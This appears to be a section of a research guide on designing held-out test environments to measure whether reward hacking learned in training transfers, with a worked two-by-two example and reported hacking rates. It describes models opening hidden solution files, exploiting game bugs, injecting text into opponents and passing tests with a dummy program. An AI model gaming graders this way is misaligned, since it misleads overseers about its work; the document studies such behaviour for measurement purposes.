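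When a model's training data is closed, an auditor can only question the model as it was before the study's training. Its answers can't show whether it had read about an exploit or worked it out during the test. The difference hardly matters for the claim that the study's training taught the model to find the exploit, because in either case the model could find it before that training.

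## Building held-out environments with less overlap

An audit finds overlap after a study has finished, but researchers can avoid much of it while designing the study by splitting their environments by component instead of by task. They list the versions of each component, for example three test harnesses and six exploit families, and assign every version to either training or testing before they add any tasks.

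A split can remove overlap in one component of the environments but not in another. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, the training and held-out Linux scenarios share vulnerability families but no specific values. In one family, for example, the training scenarios use 24 abusable programs and the scenarios for choosing between models use three others. Ten of the 12 scenarios in the final benchmark belong to families from training. The researchers kept one family, which involves the container software Docker, out of training and treat it as a separate test of transfer between families.

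### What each split lets a study claim

The table lists the components a researcher can hold out. In each row, the tasks are also new, and everything else is the same as in training.

| New in the test environments | What a rise in hacking can show | What else could explain the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | The model reuses its exploits on new tasks | Any other shared component |
| Exploit family | The model finds exploits it didn't practise, in familiar surroundings | A harness, template or domain that acts as a cue |
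| Test harness | The model hacks when different software runs the tests | An exploit that works in both harnesses, or the template |
| Prompt template | The model hacks without the training wording | A training exploit that still works |
| Domain (the kind of work) | The model hacks outside the work it trained on | The template, or an exploit that works in both domains |
| All four | The model hacks in unfamiliar settings | An exploit known from pretraining |

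Supporting the discovery claim about transfer requires held-out environments with at least a new exploit family, and supporting the general claim requires all four components to be new.

To hold out an exploit family, the researcher has to add a new exploit to the test environments and close the old ones, because the model can go on using any old exploit that still works there. The researcher also has to run a replay test to confirm that the old exploits no longer earn reward.

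A new template should change the wording but not the information or permissions given to the model. In one benchmark of planted exploits, a short warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking rate from 34.5% to 15.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. If only the held-out template contains such a warning, researchers can't attribute a change in hacking to unfamiliar wording.

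Domains are the hardest component to hold out alone, because a new kind of work usually needs a new grader and offers different exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* changes the domain, grader and exploits together when it moves from code gaming to sycophancy, so the experiment can't show which change reduced transfer. The paper also reports stronger effects from training on all three of its domains than on any one alone, but that result doesn't measure transfer to a new domain because no domain was left to test on. Khalifa and colleagues changed the domain and the usual exploit in their HumanEval test but kept the input structure, so the test falls between two rows of the table.

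The result can also depend on which family or source the researcher holds out. Quan and colleagues trained a hack detector with reinforcement learning and held out School of Reward Hacks, where its AUC rose by 0.018. This was a single run with one held-out source, and they caution that a general conclusion would need other sources and repeated runs. A transfer study with six exploit families could hold out each in turn and report all six results.

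### An invented two-by-two design

Holding out one component at a time shows whether that component matters, but the components still shared with training can cause hacking. Testing every combination of held-out components can separate their effects.

In this invented example, a researcher trains a model in one test harness with one prompt template, then tests it on the same held-out tasks in four versions. Each version uses either the training harness or a new one, and either the training template or a new one. Before training, the model hacks 5% of the tasks in every version. After training, the rates are as follows.

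| | Same template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| **Same harness** | 60% | 40% |
| **New harness** | 30% | 10% |

Let $h_{11}$ be the rate with both components the same, $h_{10}$ the rate with only the harness the same, $h_{01}$ the rate with only the template the same and $h_{00}$ the rate with both new. The effect of keeping the harness, when the template is new, is

$$h_{10} - h_{00} = 40 - 10 = 30 \text{ points}$$

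The effect of keeping the template, when the harness is new, is

$$h_{01} - h_{00} = 30 - 10 = 20 \text{ points}$$

The interaction is whatever the two components add together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

$$h_{11} - h_{10} - h_{01} + h_{00} = 60 - 40 - 30 + 10 = 0 \text{ points}$$

The remainder is the rise over the baseline when both components are new, $10 - 5 = 5$ points. The full 55-point rise is therefore 30 points from the harness, 20 from the template, none from their interaction, and a remainder of 5.

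A researcher who replaced only the template would have reported a transfer of 35 points, and one who replaced only the harness would have reported 25. Both could truthfully have said they held out a component. Comparing only the two extreme versions would have shown the drop from 60% to 10% but not its cause.

An interaction would appear if the model hacked mainly when both components matched. If the rate had been 90% with both components the same, and the other three rates had not changed, the interaction would have been 30 points. One explanation might be that the model had learned to use a particular exploit when it saw a particular wording. Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale. Keeping the harness adds 30 points with either template, but it multiplies the rate by four with the new template and by two with the old one. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before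 looking at the results.

The remainder is the evidence for a general tendency to hack, but it doesn't measure that tendency directly. It can include the effects of a shared domain, exploits known from pretraining, or the extra training itself. It can also understate the tendency. If exploits are harder to find in the new harness, a model with a strong general tendency will hack less there, and the calculation will count the difference as an effect of the harness.

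Small samples make the remainder hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, the researcher would need about 430 tasks before training and 430 after. The interaction is even less certain. With 100 tasks in each of the four versions, its 95% confidence interval extends about 17 points either way. These figures treat the tasks as independent samples and don't account for the choice of harness. With only one new harness, the researcher can't tell whether the result would hold in another.

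### Choosing among many combinations

Crossing old and new versions of four components gives 16 combinations, some of which can't exist. For example, a pytest configuration file does nothing in a harness that doesn't use pytest. With more versions of each component, there are quickly too many combinations to test them all.

Statisticians have standard methods for choosing a smaller set of combinations. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) applied one to agent scaffolds, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and keeps track of its work. They call this a harness, but it isn't a test harness. They divided the scaffold into five components and wrote three versions of each, for $3^5 = 243$ combinations. They trained on 18, chosen so that each version of one component appeared with each version of any other component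 exactly twice. A set this small can't always separate the joint effect of two components from the effect of a third, so a researcher who suspects a strong interaction should test that pair completely.

Bai and colleagues then tested the model in 18 other combinations of the same versions, and separately in Claude Code, a scaffold that was not part of their design. For Qwen3-4B trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, average success on three benchmarks rose by about 22 points in the new combinations and 13 in Claude Code, although on one benchmark the gain was slightly larger in Claude Code. These are success rates on ordinary tasks, and hacking may not follow the same pattern. But the average gains suggest that a new combination of familiar parts is an easier test than a new scaffold, so a study of hacking should also report the two results separately.

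*OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports a similar gap. A model trained in a scaffold called ZeroClaw improved by 4.6 points in Codex, a scaffold it hadn't trained in. A model trained in ZeroClaw, Codex and a third scaffold improved by 20.3 points in Codex.

Some environment components may barely affect hacking. Prasad and colleagues reran two models from BaitBench on the same tasks in a different scaffold. GPT-5.4's hacking rate rose by 4.7 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 4.2, but neither change was statistically significant. With about 100 matched runs per model, a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The experiment also tested finished models rather than training them to hack, so it doesn't show whether a learned hack would carry over to a different scaffold.

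### Planting exploits that software can detect

To hold out exploit families, a researcher has to know which exploits each environment contains and which one the model used. Both are easier to know if the researcher planted the exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 text games with planted exploits, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. A layer of software between the model and the game gives the model a simulated file system, passes on its moves and records a hack as soon as it happens, so no judge model has to interpret the transcript.

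The games contain four kinds of exploit. The model can open a hidden file with the solution or use a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it can also read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. In Wordle, the bug pads short guesses with letters from the secret word, so a one-letter guess reveals most of the answer.

Hacking rates differed greatly between the four kinds. Across 12 models, the average rate was 34.8% for exploiting bugs, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for opening solution files and 3.8% for inserting text. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited a bug in 28% of runs. A transfer study that held out only one kind could therefore find a lot of hacking or almost none, depending on the kind.

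The researchers compared already trained models rather than training their own, but their games would suit a split by exploit family. A model could be trained with only the solution files available to exploit, then tested with only the bugs. The result would support at most the discovery claim, because every game has the same kind of file system and similar instructions for using it.

The games also show why the model's memory needs to be cleared between held-out tasks. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. In a transfer study, such a model would be learning the exploit during the test, so its later hacks would reveal little about what it had learned in training.

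In a follow-up, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted exploits in 89 realistic programming and system administration tasks. A script copies each task's reference solution and tests into a folder called `admin/`, adds a note explaining what the files are for, and installs software that logs any access to them. The script can convert any task in the same file format, so producing more environments takes little work.

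It also gives every environment the same exploit. If a researcher trained on 45 of the tasks and tested on the other 44, a model could hack all of them by opening `admin/`. A script for transfer studies would have to vary the kind of leak as well as the folder's name, and keep some kinds only for testing.

The follow-up also ran four of its models on two older benchmarks. Each model hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench but at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four in the new benchmark and the least in ImpossibleBench, so the ranking of models also depends on the exploit.

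Automatic detection also makes errors. The access log misses every exploit that the researchers didn't plant, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound. It also records that a model opened a file but not why, and the model may not have been trying to cheat. Claude Opus 5, for example, read the tests for one task, matched its solution to them, and told the user so in its final report. Whether this was a hack depends on whether the user minded, which the log doesn't record.

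### Registering the test in advance

Once a study has several kinds of held-out environment, the researcher can choose which result to emphasise. Publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data (preregistration) limits that freedom.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) includes separate preregistered tests for a new task and a new exploit. Its agents, which aren't language models, learn to find keys and open doors in a simple grid world, and they receive extra rewards for events such as seeing something new or picking up an object. Metoyer used an automated search to look for the extra rewards that best helped agents learn two tasks. Before the search began, Metoyer put the code, the planned comparisons and the rules for judging them in a public repository.

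The best reward from the main search transferred well to a third task. Agents trained with it had an average success rate of 0.457 over training, compared with 0.004 for agents without extra rewards. Metoyer then returned to one of the original tasks and added an action that let the agent collect the extra reward without doing anything useful. The search had never included this action. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents achieved on that task with no extra reward.

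If the study had held out only a task, the reward would have looked robust. Metoyer concludes that selecting a reward in an environment can eliminate only the failures that occur there. The experiment doesn't show that hacking transfers, because the agents trained from scratch with the exploit available. It also covers only one held-out task and one exploit, which had no downside for the agent. It is useful for transfer studies mainly as an example of how to test new tasks and new exploits separately.

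Registration also made the failures visible. Two of the nine planned comparisons between rewards failed, and the paper reports both. One registered measure was poor because it treated more than one use of the reset action per episode as a sign of hacking, a threshold that an agent choosing actions at random would easily have passed. For a transfer study, the registered plan should list the components that the two sets of environments share, identify which version counts as fully new, and name the comparison that will decide the main claim.

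### What a cleaner test costs

Unfamiliar exploits are often harder to find, so a low hacking rate in a new environment may reflect a lack of skill. Roth and colleagues tested this in Wordle by hiding the solution file at six levels of difficulty, from telling the model where the file was in the prompt to encrypting it and placing it in a crowded set of folders. Hacking fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it every time at the easiest level and never at any other, even though the next level only required listing the contents of the current folder.

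Both models can easily list a folder, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain that drop. They may not have thought to look, or they may have taken the prompt's mention of the file as permission to open it. A low rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

Researchers can estimate how often the trained model is able to hack by asking it to hack the same environments. Suppose that in the two-by-two example it succeeds on 90% of the tasks when both components are the same and 20% when both are new. Its unprompted rates of 60% and 10% are then two-thirds and one-half of its prompted rates. By that measure, the model is almost as willing to hack in the new setting but much less able to. The comparison fails if the model refuses the request, so the researcher needs to check for refusals.

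If the held-out tasks are harder to solve honestly, models could hack more there even without transfer from training. In Wordle and two other puzzles, most models hacked more as the puzzle became harder. Using the same tasks in every version, as in the two-by-two design, avoids this problem.

Splitting environments by several components also leaves few to use. Suppose a researcher has 800 environments and labels half the versions of each of four components as old and half as new. If the versions are evenly mixed, only one environment in 16 has all four old, which leaves 50 for training, and another 50 have all four new. The other 700 mix old and new versions, so they are useful only for testing those combinations. Many environments also contain no exploit that a model can find. Bercovich and colleagues collected 331 hackable environments from 1,860 tasks, or about 18%, after more than 40,000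 attempts. A researcher who doesn't check for exploits may fill the held-out set with tasks that can't reveal hacking.

Keeping environments private, as Yudelson and Ivanov did with their code, keeps them out of later models' pretraining data, but it also stops other researchers from repeating the test. By contrast, the 89 terminal tasks are public, along with 2,225 transcripts, some of which show models finding and using the planted files. Future models may therefore have been trained on text about the `admin/` folder before anyone tests them on it.

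Researchers can partly solve this by publishing the program that generates the environments but keeping the particular exploits and locations private. They can also publish a hash of the private files before training and release the files later, so that others can confirm the files didn't change in between. Until the release, outsiders have to trust the reported result.

### Is a test without shared frameworks realistic?

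A developer might object that the test should measure behaviour with this overlap included, because real systems share test frameworks too. A coding model trained with pytest will be used with pytest again after release, so test environments without it measure behaviour in a setting that few of the model's users have.

The objection is right about predicting behaviour after release. If a company's users run the training harness but write their own prompts, the 40% in the invented example is a better forecast than the 10%. A test that removed the harness would make the model look much safer than it is in use.

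But the company also needs to know what would happen if it repaired the harness or moved to another one. The 10% rate with both components new is a better guide to that than the 40% rate, because it measures how much hacking persists without the familiar harness and wording. A low rate suggests that repairs could remove most of the problem, at least until the model finds new exploits. If the rate in the new harness had also been 40%, repairing the old one would have achieved little, and the company would have needed to change its training.

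A study should report both figures separately, because a combined average depends on how many environments of each kind the researcher included. Adding more pytest tasks to the test set could raise the average without any change in the model.

New components don't have to be artificial either. A researcher who trains with pytest can test with JUnit, a widely used framework for Java, or with a grader that compares the results of database queries. Both are realistic settings for a coding model, and exploits specific to pytest don't work in them. Some overlap may still remain. If the build software around JUnit reports success through its exit status, as pytest does, GPT-OSS's dummy shell program could pass the tests in both.
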